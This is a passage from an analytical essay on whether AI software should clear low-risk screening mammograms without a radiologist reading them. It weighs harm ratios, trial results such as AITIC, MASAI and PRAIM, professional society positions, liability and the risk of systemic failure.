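sensitivity − [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × (1 − specificity) / 162

This utility measure is Vickers and Elkin's net benefit divided by prevalence, with a weight of 1/162. It leaves out the cost of reading, so a system that clears many mammograms without changing utility is still useful.

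The American study, by Yala and colleagues, covered 26,540 mammograms, each read by one radiologist. At the researchers' chosen threshold, an early deep-learning model would have cleared 19.3% of them. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. Fan and colleagues calculated that utility rose from 0.850 to 0.851, with a 72% probability that it had improved. They could not conclude that the software improved screening, but it would have saved almost a fifth of the readings with no measurable loss.

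Yala's appendix also gave results for fixed shares of mammograms cleared. Based on these results, utility was lower at every share than without the software. It was 0.847 with 20% cleared, 0.835 with 30%, and 0.793 with 50%. The drop became clear only above 30%. (The text of the FDA paper gives the drop at 30% as 5%, but its table implies about 2%.)

Clearing 19.3% raised utility and clearing 20% lowered it, but the difference comes down to roughly one cancer. Sensitivity was 90.1% at 19.3% and 89.5% at 20%, in a study with about 186 cancers. Clearing 19.3% avoids about 200 needless recalls for each cancer lost, more than the required 162, while clearing 20% avoids only about 100. The study is too small to show which ratio is closer to the truth.

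The table below applies the same figures to 100,000 mammograms with 700 cancers to show what each further tenth of the mammograms adds. It counts only the cancers that radiologists had found and again assumes that a reading costs a fiftieth as much as a needless recall. Each step is worthwhile if a missed cancer is worth fewer needless recalls than the number in the last column.

| Increase in cleared share | Additional cancers lost | Additional needless recalls avoided | Break-even ratio |
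|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% to 10% | 3.5 | 397 | 171 |
| 10% to 20% | 4.2 | 397 | 142 |
| 20% to 30% | 10.5 | 497 | 66 |
| 30% to 40% | 14.7 | 596 | 54 |
| 40% to 50% | 22.4 | 596 | 36 |

At a ratio of 162, only the first tenth is worth clearing. At a ratio of 81, clearing 30% gives a net gain over clearing nothing, equivalent to avoiding about 420 needless recalls per 100,000 mammograms, but clearing 20% gains about 570. A study that compared only 30% with nothing would find an improvement and could easily recommend clearing too much. The first two rows are each based on about one cancer in the original data, so the exact break-even ratios are very uncertain, but the steep fall after 20% is easier to trust.

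The other study, by Larsen and colleagues, used 122,969 Norwegian mammograms, each read by two radiologists. European radiologists recall fewer women than American ones do, so Fan and colleagues estimated a separate ratio. They fitted a curve to published data on recall and detection and measured its slope at Norway's recall rate of 3.2%, which gave a ratio of 111.

| Cleared share | Recall rate | Cancers detected | Change in utility |
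|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 3.2% | 0.61% | |
| 30% | 2.6% | 0.60% | −1.5% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 0.58% | −3% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 0.53% | −11% |

Utility fell at every share, but only slightly until the last one. The saved readings make up for this loss only if they cost enough. On these figures, clearing the first 30% is worthwhile if the two readings together cost more than about a thirtieth of a needless recall, and going from 30% to 50% is worthwhile if they cost more than about a twentieth. Going from 50% to 70% is worthwhile only if they cost more than a quarter of a needless recall, which seems unlikely because a recall means further imaging and sometimes a biopsy.

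These simulations assume that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as before. Fan and colleagues expect radiologists to adjust to the higher share of cancers, so they treat the simulated utility as a lower bound. Both studies also date from 2022 or earlier and used older software. A better system could clear more mammograms at the same ratio.

### Disputes about the ratio

The weakest part of the method is the assumption that radiologists already balance the two errors correctly. If American radiologists recall too many women, perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed cancer, 162 is too high, and a threshold based on it copies their mistake into the software. The gap between 162 and 111 makes such a mistake more plausible. A missed cancer is presumably about as harmful in Norway as in the United States, so some of the gap probably reflects training and custom.

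In the Dutch study *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 radiologists scored their suspicion on 40,829 screening examinations. The programme recalled 2.33% of the women. Recalling fewer would have missed many cancers, while recalling more would have found few extra ones. The programme's recall rate is therefore sensible for a wide range of ratios, so we can infer little from it about which ratio is right.

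Even a correct ratio for American screening may not apply elsewhere. Abbey, Gallas and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative Statistical Properties of Expected Utility and Area Under the ROC Curve*, warned against using it for other countries or other medical tasks, and knew of no suitable ratio even for diagnostic mammography. Similarly, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the probability at which treatment should start. That probability also depends on how individual doctors and patients weigh the risks.

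The harm of a miss may also vary with the software's score. *The threshold model revisited* examines the classic threshold model's assumption that harm and probability are independent. Missing the cancers with the lowest scores does less harm than average if they grow slowly, but it may do more if many are aggressive cancers that are still barely visible.

Some methods try to avoid choosing a ratio. In 1957, Chow proposed fixing the share of cases that the machine rejects and then minimising errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that costs are usually unknown in practice and describes methods that limit this share. A hospital could do the same by deciding how many mammograms its radiologists can read and clearing the safest of the rest. This approach is practical, but it still requires a judgement about harm. If hiring another radiologist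 would find one more cancer for every 2,000 readings, a hospital that declines to hire her has decided that finding this cancer is not worth 2,000 readings and the needless recalls they bring.

There is also a moral objection, which is that the clinic saves the cost of a reading while a woman whose cancer the software clears bears the harm. Adding the two together can hide a transfer from her to the clinic. One answer is to set r to zero, which leaves only harms to patients in the calculation and lowers the threshold to about 1 in 2,200. A woman who accepts the ratio and whose risk is below that threshold has reason to prefer that nobody reads her mammogram. For risks between 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 1,700, only the saved time justifies clearing. That may still be a good reason if radiologists are scarce and spend the time on sicker patients, but it is much weaker if the clinic keeps the money.

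The usual reply to doubts about the ratio is to calculate the results for a range of values and see whether the decision changes. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2009), in *An equivalent relative utility metric for evaluating screening mammography*, proposed a related measure for studies in which a new method finds more cancers but also causes more recalls. Decision curves also show results over a range. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, for example, compares opioid misuse screening tools at every threshold from 5% to 50%. Someone still has to choose the range, and one that starts at 5% would be useless for clearing mammograms, where the threshold is below 0.1%.

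For the clearing rule, the lowest and highest estimates of the ratio give these thresholds, with s and f as before:

| Harm of a missed cancer, in needless recalls | Readings are free | A reading costs 0.02 | A reading costs 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 66 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 360 |
| 162 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 880 |
| 227 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 1,200 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of almost nine, but the decision can vary less than the threshold does. With Yala's figures and a reading cost of 0.02, someone who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 227 needless recalls would let the software clear no mammograms. Someone who thinks it is as bad as 66 would let the software clear up to 30%, so the two would still agree that it shouldn't clear half.

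## Third view: compare the whole pathway with the one it replaces

People who hold the third view accept clearing if the whole pathway, from the mammogram to the woman's result, does at least as well as the one it replaces. They compare whole pathways because clearing can affect how the remaining mammograms are read. Radiologists who no longer read the most ordinary mammograms may do better on the rest, and the software can mark suspicious spots for them. The simulations by Yala and Larsen did not include such changes, so clearing could only reduce the number of cancers found.

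The existing pathway leaves room for improvement. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that Swedish radiologists working in pairs without AI found 73.8% of cancers, and the rest were interval cancers. A pathway that misses a few cancers by clearing examinations automatically could make up for them by finding more of the remaining quarter. In 2019, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* suggested doing this by having radiologists more readily recall women whose examinations they still read.

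### Double reading and paired trials

Programmes in which two radiologists read each mammogram differ in what they do when the two disagree. In Norway and Germany, radiologists discuss the case before deciding whether to recall the woman. In the Spanish city of Córdoba, the programme recalls her if either radiologist wants to (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*). Software that clears a mammogram in Córdoba therefore replaces two people, either of whom could have caught the cancer, which is a harder standard to meet than in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

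No trial can prove that two pathways perform identically, so researchers testing whether a new one is good enough choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of performance they will accept. They then measure the difference in performance between the pathways and calculate its confidence interval. The new pathway passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

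In a paired trial, both pathways assess the same examinations, so neither can benefit from having healthier women or clearer images. Doctors also follow up a suspicious result from either pathway, so they investigate cancers that only one pathway found. Studies of old images usually cannot show what follow-up would have found in a woman whom only the software flagged.

### The Córdoba trial

Radiologists in Córdoba ran a paired trial called AITIC between March 2022 and January 2024 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes AITIC in detail. The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71, of whom 17,333 had a standard digital mammogram and 13,968 had tomosynthesis.

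In one pathway, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and cleared those that scored 1 to 7. Two radiologists read the rest with Transpara's help.

| | Two readers, no AI | AI pathway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Examinations cleared | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
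| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI pathway found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings. Both pathways found 174 of the cancers, the AI pathway alone found 54, and the two unaided readers alone found 24. If the pathways were equally good, the 78 cancers on which they differed should have split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 54 to 24 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. This comparison is possible because both pathways were tested on the same women. If the totals of 228 and 198 cancers had come from two separate groups of 31,301 women, chance could easily have explained the difference.

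The trial's recall rate did not meet the standard for non-inferiority. The margin was a relative difference of 5%, so the rate could rise from 4.8% to about 5.0%, but it rose by 14.8%, to 5.5%. Because the measured increase is larger than the margin, a confidence interval around it cannot lie entirely inside the margin. OncoDaily reports this result correctly, while Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that the recall rate met the standard. The team's registered hypothesis, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, covered recalls as well as detection, so the pathway failed one of the trial's own tests.

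It is harder to say how much that failure matters. The published rates imply that the AI pathway recalled about 190 more healthy women than double reading did and found 30 more cancers, or roughly six needless recalls per extra cancer. Even by Abbey and colleagues' lowest estimate, one missed cancer is as bad as 66 needless recalls. By that estimate, the AI pathway was much better despite failing on recalls. Using the same 5% margin for both measures hides this, because 5% of the detected cancers is 10 women and 5% of the recalls is about 75.

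Finding the extra cancers may benefit women less than finding the average cancer, though. The AI pathway found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Given the totals, about 16 of the 30 extra cancers were invasive and 14 were in situ. Some carcinomas in situ would never have harmed the woman, and finding one of those leads to treatment she did not need. But even if only the invasive cancers count, there were still just 12 needless recalls for each. Comparing whole pathways therefore still requires a judgment about how many needless recalls are acceptable to find one more cancer.

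### The cancers that the software cleared

Of the 24 cancers that only the unaided readers found, 11 were on examinations that Transpara had cleared, and 13 were on examinations that radiologists had read with its help and judged normal. In practice, no woman missed a diagnosis as a result, because the unaided readers had found all 24.

Eleven misses in 19,917 cleared examinations is about 1 in 1,800, but nine of them were in tomosynthesis. Multiplying the number of women in each group by the reported reduction in readings (62.1% for digital mammography and 65.5% for tomosynthesis) gives the approximate number cleared:

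| | Cleared | Cancers found by unaided readers | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digital mammography | about 10,760 | 2 | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 44,000 to 1 in 1,500 |
| Tomosynthesis | about 9,150 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 540 |
| Both | 19,917 | 11 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 1,000 |

The intervals are wide and overlap. Still, if the software were equally safe with both techniques, there would be a less than 2% chance of at least nine of the eleven misses occurring with tomosynthesis. A programme that uses tomosynthesis should not rely on the combined figure.

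The tomosynthesis rate is also too high under the second view. If a missed cancer is as bad as 162 needless recalls, the clearing threshold for a single reader is about 1 in 1,700. Adding the cost of a second reading would raise it only to about 1 in 1,400. The average tomosynthesis rate of 1 in 1,000 exceeds both thresholds, and the rate is probably higher still for examinations just below the software's cutoff. However, tomosynthesis takes longer to read, so clearing it saves more time per case.

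All of these rates are lower than the true miss rate because they include only cancers that at least one unaided reader noticed. Some cleared women will have had cancers that nobody noticed.

Radiologists had trouble with the 11 cancers too. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), 91% of them, which must mean 10 of the 11, had been detected by only one of the two standard readers. The company, which makes Transpara, compares these 11 cancers with the 54 that double reading missed. This makes its product look better than it should, because the AI pathway missed 24 in all. The company also acknowledges that American and European authorities have not approved Transpara for clearing mammograms.

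### Did clearing help, or did the AI support?

The main objection to the trial is that it changed two things at once. Transpara cleared some examinations and helped radiologists read the others, and only that help could have increased the number of cancers found. On the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read in both pathways, they found 187 cancers without the software and 228 with it, a gain of 41. On the cleared examinations, the AI pathway lost 11. A programme could have kept the gain and avoided the loss by using the software only to support radiologists. The objectors say clearing should be compared with this pathway, because a programme that owns the software can choose either.

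The objection applies most clearly to tomosynthesis, where detection barely changed. In digital mammography, the AI pathway's detection rate rose by 1.6 per 1,000, which accounts for about 28 of the 30 extra cancers. Since clearing cases without review missed nine cancers in tomosynthesis, AI support must have found about eleven additional ones there, and the misses offset most of that gain.

The same programme had already tried support without clearing. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared 11,998 women screened in the first year with Transpara with a matched group from the year before. Two radiologists read every examination in both years. With the software, they found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.8, and recalls rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. Recalls rose by about the same amount in AITIC, which suggests that the rise comes from the support, since clearing can only prevent recalls. The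 size of the gain in detection is less certain, because the comparison was not randomised and the earlier year began in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed who came for screening.

The AITIC figures give a rough estimate of how many more cancers human readers would find in the cleared examinations. Two readers might find all 11. A single reader picked at random would find about six, because both standard readers saw one of the cancers and only one of them saw each of the other 10, so a single reader would find about half of those.

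| Pathway with AI support | Readings | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-scoring examinations cleared | 22,768 | 228 |
| One reader on low-scoring examinations | 42,685 | about 234 |
| Two readers on everything | 62,602 | up to 239 |

The last two rows are estimates that assume radiologists who know the software gave a low score would look as carefully as radiologists who don't know the score. They support the objection in that each additional reader would find more cancers. But the first additional reader would read about 3,300 examinations for each cancer found, and the second about 4,000. In examinations that scored 8 to 10, radiologists found one cancer per 100 readings.

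Defenders of clearing reply that radiologists' time is limited, so the pathway that would be best with unlimited readers is not always available. In AITIC, the pathway with clearing needed about 0.73 readings per woman. Having a single reader check the low-scoring examinations would take 19,917 readings, enough to screen about 27,000 more women using the pathway with clearing. At the trial's detection rate, screening those women would find about 200 cancers, compared with six from reading the low-scoring examinations.

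That reply works only if those women go unscreened because there are too few readers. Screening them also takes mammography machines, staff to take the images, and doctors to follow up the recalls. If the programme already screens everyone it invites, the saved readings must bring some other benefit, such as shorter waits for women with symptoms. If the only benefit is lower spending, the programme is giving up the detection of about six to eleven cancers per 31,301 women to save money. That may still be a reasonable choice, but the programme should then defend it on financial grounds.

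### Pathways that keep a reader on low-risk cases

Some programmes use AI to save time without letting it clear any cases. The largest randomised trial of such a pathway is MASAI, in Sweden, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read the examinations that the AI system, Transpara, scored 1 to 9, and two read those that it scored 10, so every woman had at least one human reader.

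In MASAI, the AI pathway found 29% more cancers than standard double reading and needed 44% fewer readings, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Its sensitivity was 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both had a specificity of 98.5%. Like AITIC, MASAI improved detection, but it left no examination unread. It is stronger evidence than AITIC because it randomly assigned women to the two pathways and followed them for two years.

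A double-reading programme that keeps one reader on every examination can save at most half of its readings. MASAI came close to that limit, and AITIC went well past it because it did not keep a reader on every examination. In countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the Swedish approach used in MASAI would save no readings, since there is no second reader to remove. Programmes there can cut readings only by letting software clear some cases without a reader.

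The PRAIM study in Germany comes closest to directly comparing AI support with clearing to the same support without it. In the study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer made by Vara. The viewer tagged unsuspicious examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for when a radiologist called a very suspicious examination normal, an alert that showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Detection was 17.6% higher with the viewer than without it. Recalls were 2.5% lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

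The researchers then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal:

| Change from double reading without AI | Tagged examinations read | Tagged examinations cleared (simulated) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers detected | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Recalls | −2.5% | −15.0% |
| Readings | no change | −56.7% |

Clearing the tagged examinations would have given up only about a twentieth of the gain. In the group that used the viewer, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or about 1 in 7,700. They also recalled 1,885 women without cancer, about 94 for each cancer found. Reading a tagged examination took 39 seconds on average. If both radiologists took that long, they spent roughly 170 hours in total for each cancer found. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 162 needless recalls would not clear these examinations just to avoid the recalls,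 but might if radiologists could spend those hours on other patients.

The simulation probably makes clearing look somewhat safer than it is, because radiologists could see the tag and may have looked less carefully as a result. Those who did not use Vara's viewer found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged, or about 1 in 4,300. PRAIM was also not randomised. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the viewer and then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones, so the researchers had to correct for a serious imbalance between the groups. Some of the researchers were Vara employees.

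### A million Norwegian examinations

A trial of 31,301 women contains too few missed cancers to show where to set the threshold for clearing mammograms. In a much larger study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran Vara's software on Norwegian mammograms from 2004 to 2021 that two radiologists had each read. The data included 5,977 cancers found at screening and 1,812 interval cancers.

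If the software had cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, it would have cleared 107 (1.8%) of the cancers found at screening and 625 (34.5%) of the interval cancers. That is 732 cancers in about 712,000 examinations, or roughly one in 970.

The average again hides what happens near the threshold. The study also gives results for clearing 50%, 80% and 90%, so the cancers added by each step can be found by subtraction:

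| Increase in cleared share | Examinations added | Cancers added | Examinations per cancer | Of these, found by radiologists | Readings per cancer found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% to 50% | 508,604 | 363 | 1,400 | 21 | 48,400 |
| 50% to 70% | 203,442 | 369 | 550 | 86 | 4,700 |
| 70% to 80% | 101,721 | 306 | 330 | 93 | 2,200 |
| 80% to 90% | 101,721 | 501 | 200 | 223 | 900 |

The examinations between 50% and 70% contain more cancers than the first half, although there are fewer than half as many examinations. Their cancer rate is 1 in 550, compared with the average of 1 in 970.

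The last two columns matter more for the decision, because a reading helps only if the radiologist notices the cancer. In the first half, pairs of radiologists read more than half a million mammograms and found 21 cancers, which is hard to justify. If a reading counts as a fiftieth of a needless recall, as assumed earlier, then the readings for each cancer found in the 50% to 70% step are equivalent to 95 needless recalls. Radiologists also caused actual needless recalls in that step. Fan and colleagues estimated a ratio of 111 for Norway, so the decision is close for this step. In the next step, the readings are equivalent to 44 needless recalls per cancer. Even if radiologists recalled healthy women there as often as in the whole programme, the total would be only about 73. On these assumptions, a programme should stop clearing mammograms automatically somewhere near 70%.

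A pathway that cleared more than that could easily pass a non-inferiority trial. Clearing 80% would lose 3.4% of the cancers found at screening, which is less than AITIC's 5% margin. If AI support found extra cancers among the remaining examinations, the pathway could pass with even more cleared. The extra detections would then hide that radiologists should have read many of the cleared mammograms. Comparing whole pathways can show that a new service is better than the old one, but not that the software clears the right share of cases. To find the right share, researchers have to compare several clearing thresholds within the new pathway.

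At 70%, the software would have cleared 107 cancers that were found at screening. Twelve of these were not subtle, since both Norwegian radiologists had given them at least an intermediate suspicion score. Hovda and colleagues concede that the software should most likely have scored these 12 higher.

### What interval cancers can and cannot show

The 625 women behind the 34.5% figure had left without a diagnosis even after two radiologists read their mammograms. Clearing 70% would therefore lower the programme's sensitivity only from 76.7% to a little over 75%, if every interval cancer counts as a miss.

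Many interval cancers cannot be found at screening by a person or by software. Dense tissue hides some, and others grow so fast that there was little or nothing to see at screening. The Norwegian tumours fit the fast-growth explanation. Of the invasive interval cancers with low software scores, 39% were of the highest grade, compared with 25% of those with the highest scores. Triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, made up 19% of the low-score group and 7% of the highest-score group. A human reader would probably not have helped most of the women with low scores, although their cancers were among the most dangerous.

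Other interval cancers were visible, but the original readers overlooked them. Hovda and colleagues cite a review in which radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms, knowing that the women had later been diagnosed. Among interval cancers that at least one original reader had scored above the lowest level of suspicion, the reviewers judged that 21% had been missed. Knowing the diagnosis makes such signs easier to find, so this share may be too high.

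The software did separate the interval cancers to some extent. Clearing 70% of mammograms at random would have included about 70% of them, twice as many as the software did. There would be 0.9 interval cancers per 1,000 among the examinations the software cleared and 3.9 per 1,000 among the rest. Radiologists would therefore still read the mammograms of two-thirds of the women whose cancers the old pathway missed. They could find more of those cancers if they used the software's marks and the time they had saved, but old readings cannot show whether they would.

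Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, also help show why a pathway finds more cancers. It may be finding dangerous ones earlier, or finding harmless ones that would never have caused symptoms. In the first case, interval cancers should fall. In MASAI there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just inside the trial's 20% margin, so the AI pathway passed, but the result is also compatible with no improvement. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which is encouraging, although the numbers are small.

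A paired trial such as AITIC cannot show how clearing changes the number of interval cancers, because each woman had both readings and the programme recalled her if either found something suspicious. If only the unaided readers noticed a cancer, the woman was treated, so nobody can see whether it would have become an interval cancer under the AI pathway. If both readings missed the cancer, any interval cancer that followed counts equally against both pathways. Only a trial that gives different women different pathways can make this comparison.

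MASAI had that design, but a human still read every examination, so its result may not hold for a programme that clears some women without human review. The AITIC figures suggest that removing the single reader from low-scoring examinations would miss about six cancers in 31,301 women, or 0.2 per 1,000. If all of those became interval cancers, MASAI's interval cancer rate with AI would rise from 1.55 to about 1.75 per 1,000, almost exactly the rate without AI. Some would instead go unnoticed until the next screening, and the two countries' programmes differ, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

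## Fourth view: a person should look at every case

The fourth view is that a qualified person should look at every case before a patient receives a normal result. Some people hold this view only until there is better evidence for automated clearing, which a good trial could provide. Others think patients are entitled to a human decision, however accurate the software becomes. The main radiology societies belong mostly to the first group.

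### What the professional societies recommend

After an FDA workshop on AI in imaging, the American College of Radiology (2020) and the RSNA wrote to the agency that autonomous software "should not be implemented at this time". As Ridley reported, they objected that equipment and imaging methods vary between hospitals, that software often performs poorly on varied groups of patients, and that nobody had a reliable way to make sure it kept working.

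They said they could change their minds if the software were as safe and effective as the physicians it replaced, but that the FDA should first wait until supervised products were more common and had a documented safety record. The letter dates from June 2020, before the results of AITIC, MASAI and PRAIM, so its account of the evidence is out of date. But those studies do not fully answer the letter, because in all three a radiologist still looked at every woman's images.

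The American College of Radiology has kept a similar position. In 2026 its council approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It recommends that only clinicians who can judge whether the software's output is correct use the software, and it advises against passing on that output until a clinician has worked it into the report. A practice that followed this advice could not let software clear cases without a clinician's review. However, the preamble describes the document as educational, not a legal standard of care.

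Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, present the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations. They regard commercial AI tools as aids "at best", which radiologists may overrule without explaining why. Their main reason was the lack of evidence on long-term outcomes. MASAI's interval cancer results, published five months later, provide some of that evidence, but only for a pathway with at least one human reader. The society already accepted that AI could partly replace one of two readers.

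The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* are more cautious. In the July 2026 version, the expert panel suggests adding AI to double reading but advises against replacing double reading with one radiologist supported by AI. The panel did not consider letting AI clear cases without any radiologist, though experts unwilling to remove one radiologist would presumably not remove both. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low, so new trials could easily change the recommendations.

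In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but expects that it could play a greater role in time. The College wants regulators to demand more evidence for tools that act more independently. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists' *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) also advocates keeping a human in the loop.

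These societies represent people who would lose some of their work to automated clearing. They also know that work better than anyone else, so each of their arguments deserves to be tested separately.

### Findings the software was not built to look for

A radiologist checking a chest X-ray for pneumonia may notice a tumour or a broken rib, which doctors call an incidental or secondary finding. Software that looks only for pneumonia would treat the same X-ray as negative, and if it cleared the case, nobody would see the tumour. In their 2020 letter, the American societies asked that autonomous software be able to identify secondary findings and take account of the patient's circumstances, Radiology Business reported.

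This is a strong objection to clearing a case because one condition is absent. The clearing threshold in the second view should apply to the total risk of everything serious that a reader might find. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,700 and the software estimates the risk of pneumonia at 1 in 5,000. If the patient also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally serious condition that the software doesn't check for, and a radiologist would be as likely to find it as pneumonia, the case should go to the radiologist. A draft by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, would require AI platforms to list the abnormalities they checked for, which would at least show which risks remain.

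The objection is weaker for mammograms, which show little apart from the breast and part of the armpit. Software can also learn to look for more conditions. And a finding helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. In the same letter, the American societies complained that findings such as emphysema, fatty liver and osteoporosis often appear in radiology reports but never reach the patient's list of medical problems. They suggested that autonomous software could help by measuring these conditions and notifying the patient's doctors directly. They therefore objected to software closing a case that no radiologist had seen, but not to software adding a finding on its own.

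### A named person who answers for the result

When a radiologist signs a report, the patient knows who made the decision and can ask for an explanation. If the radiologist makes a mistake, she can apologise or lose her licence, which software cannot do. Supporters of human review also expect her to take more care because she may have to defend her decision later.

But someone can take responsibility for cleared cases without looking at each one. A clinic could name the doctor who chose the software, set its threshold and decides when to switch it off. That doctor would answer for all the cleared cases, as a laboratory director answers for blood tests that nobody repeats by hand. In its practice parameter, the College already asks practices to set up a group, including at least one physician, to oversee the selection, testing and monitoring of software.

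Requiring a person to sign off on every case can also place responsibility on the wrong person. According to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A radiologist who must approve hundreds of software results an hour would be in this position. Human review of every case gives patients real accountability only if the reviewer has enough time to question the software's results.

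#### Who is liable for a miss

If software misses a woman's cancer on a mammogram that no radiologist read, she cannot blame a radiologist. She could bring a claim against the clinic that chose the software or against its manufacturer. Existing professional guidance does not settle which of them should pay, because both the American practice parameter and the British draft assume that a physician interprets the image. The American parameter holds practices and physicians liable for care that physicians provide, and the British draft leaves radiologists legally responsible for interpreting images, whether or not they use AI.

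The Royal College of Radiologists lists several proposals for assigning liability. The manufacturer could share it with the hospital or with the government, or bear it alone when software works autonomously. The College notes that there is little case law and calls for a national deliberation. The American College of Radiology (2026) told the US health department that it is unclear who is responsible when software that falls outside medical device regulation makes an error.

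The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A patient will not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, but she will still have to show that the product was defective and caused her harm. Showing a defect could be difficult. The invented system misses one cancer in every 1,845 cases it clears. If its manufacturer disclosed that rate, a court would have to decide whether a miss within it counts as a defect or as an accepted limit.

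American patients face a different obstacle because the Supreme Court, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), blocked most state-law claims over devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Manufacturers have much less protection from such claims when a device reaches the market because it resembles an existing product. A patient's chance of compensation may therefore depend on the regulatory route the manufacturer took.

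It is also difficult to prove that a human reader would have made a difference. Under English law, a patient generally has to show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. A single reader would probably have found only about half of the cancers that the software cleared in AITIC. A woman with one of these cancers would struggle to show that a radiologist would have caught it, and she would then have to show that finding it earlier would have changed the outcome.

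### One fault in every clinic

A faulty software update can harm more patients than a careless radiologist can, because it affects every clinic that installs it. Seven radiology and medical physics organisations warned in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* that widespread use of autonomous systems can increase the risk of serious systemic errors.

Such errors would add up quickly in the invented system. If an update lowered its sensitivity from 95% to 80%, it would miss 140 cancers in every 100,000 mammograms instead of 35. A national programme that screens a million women a year would miss 1,050 more cancers a year, or about 20 more every week until someone noticed. The European Commission's panel suggests that a radiologist read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. About 77 of 11,000 mammograms would involve cancer, so a radiologist who read that many would miss about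 12 more cancers a year if her sensitivity fell by the same 15 percentage points.

This is one of the best arguments for the fourth view, because a human reader can catch a cancer even if nobody has noticed that the software has become worse. People who supervise only the system must find the fault before they can protect patients. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that its members already worry about unannounced updates, and it wants the regulator to review every significant change to a model.

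Reading every case is also the most expensive protection. A programme could instead install an update in a few clinics first, or run the old and new versions side by side and have radiologists read the cases on which the two versions disagree. These precautions work well against sudden faults in an update, but less well against slow changes in patients or equipment, which may affect both versions equally.

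### Readers who rarely see a normal case

Radiologists learn what cancer looks like partly by seeing thousands of healthy breasts. If software clears the most clearly normal images, radiologists may become worse at recognising the normal range, and trainees may never learn it. American regulations also require physicians who interpret mammograms to read at least 960 every two years to stay qualified.

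In AITIC, radiologists in the AI pathway read 36% of the examinations. A radiologist who used to read 6,000 a year would read about 2,200, well below the European panel's suggested minimum. The programme could instead employ fewer radiologists and keep each at 6,000. Each would see about 125 women with cancer a year instead of about 50, and so get more practice at finding cancer but less at recognising plainly normal breasts. The panel rated the evidence for its suggested volumes as very low certainty, so nobody can say how harmful this change would be.

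Trainees could practise on archived mammograms from women whose later health is known. For ordinary AI support, the British college's draft similarly suggests hiding the software's marks until the trainee has formed her own opinion.

The radiologists themselves would be harder to replace. If a regulator withdraws the software, a programme that has shrunk its workforce cannot go back to reading every case the next week. Anyone who counts the saved salaries as a benefit of automated clearing should also count the cost of keeping enough spare readers to cope with a failure.

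### What patients accept

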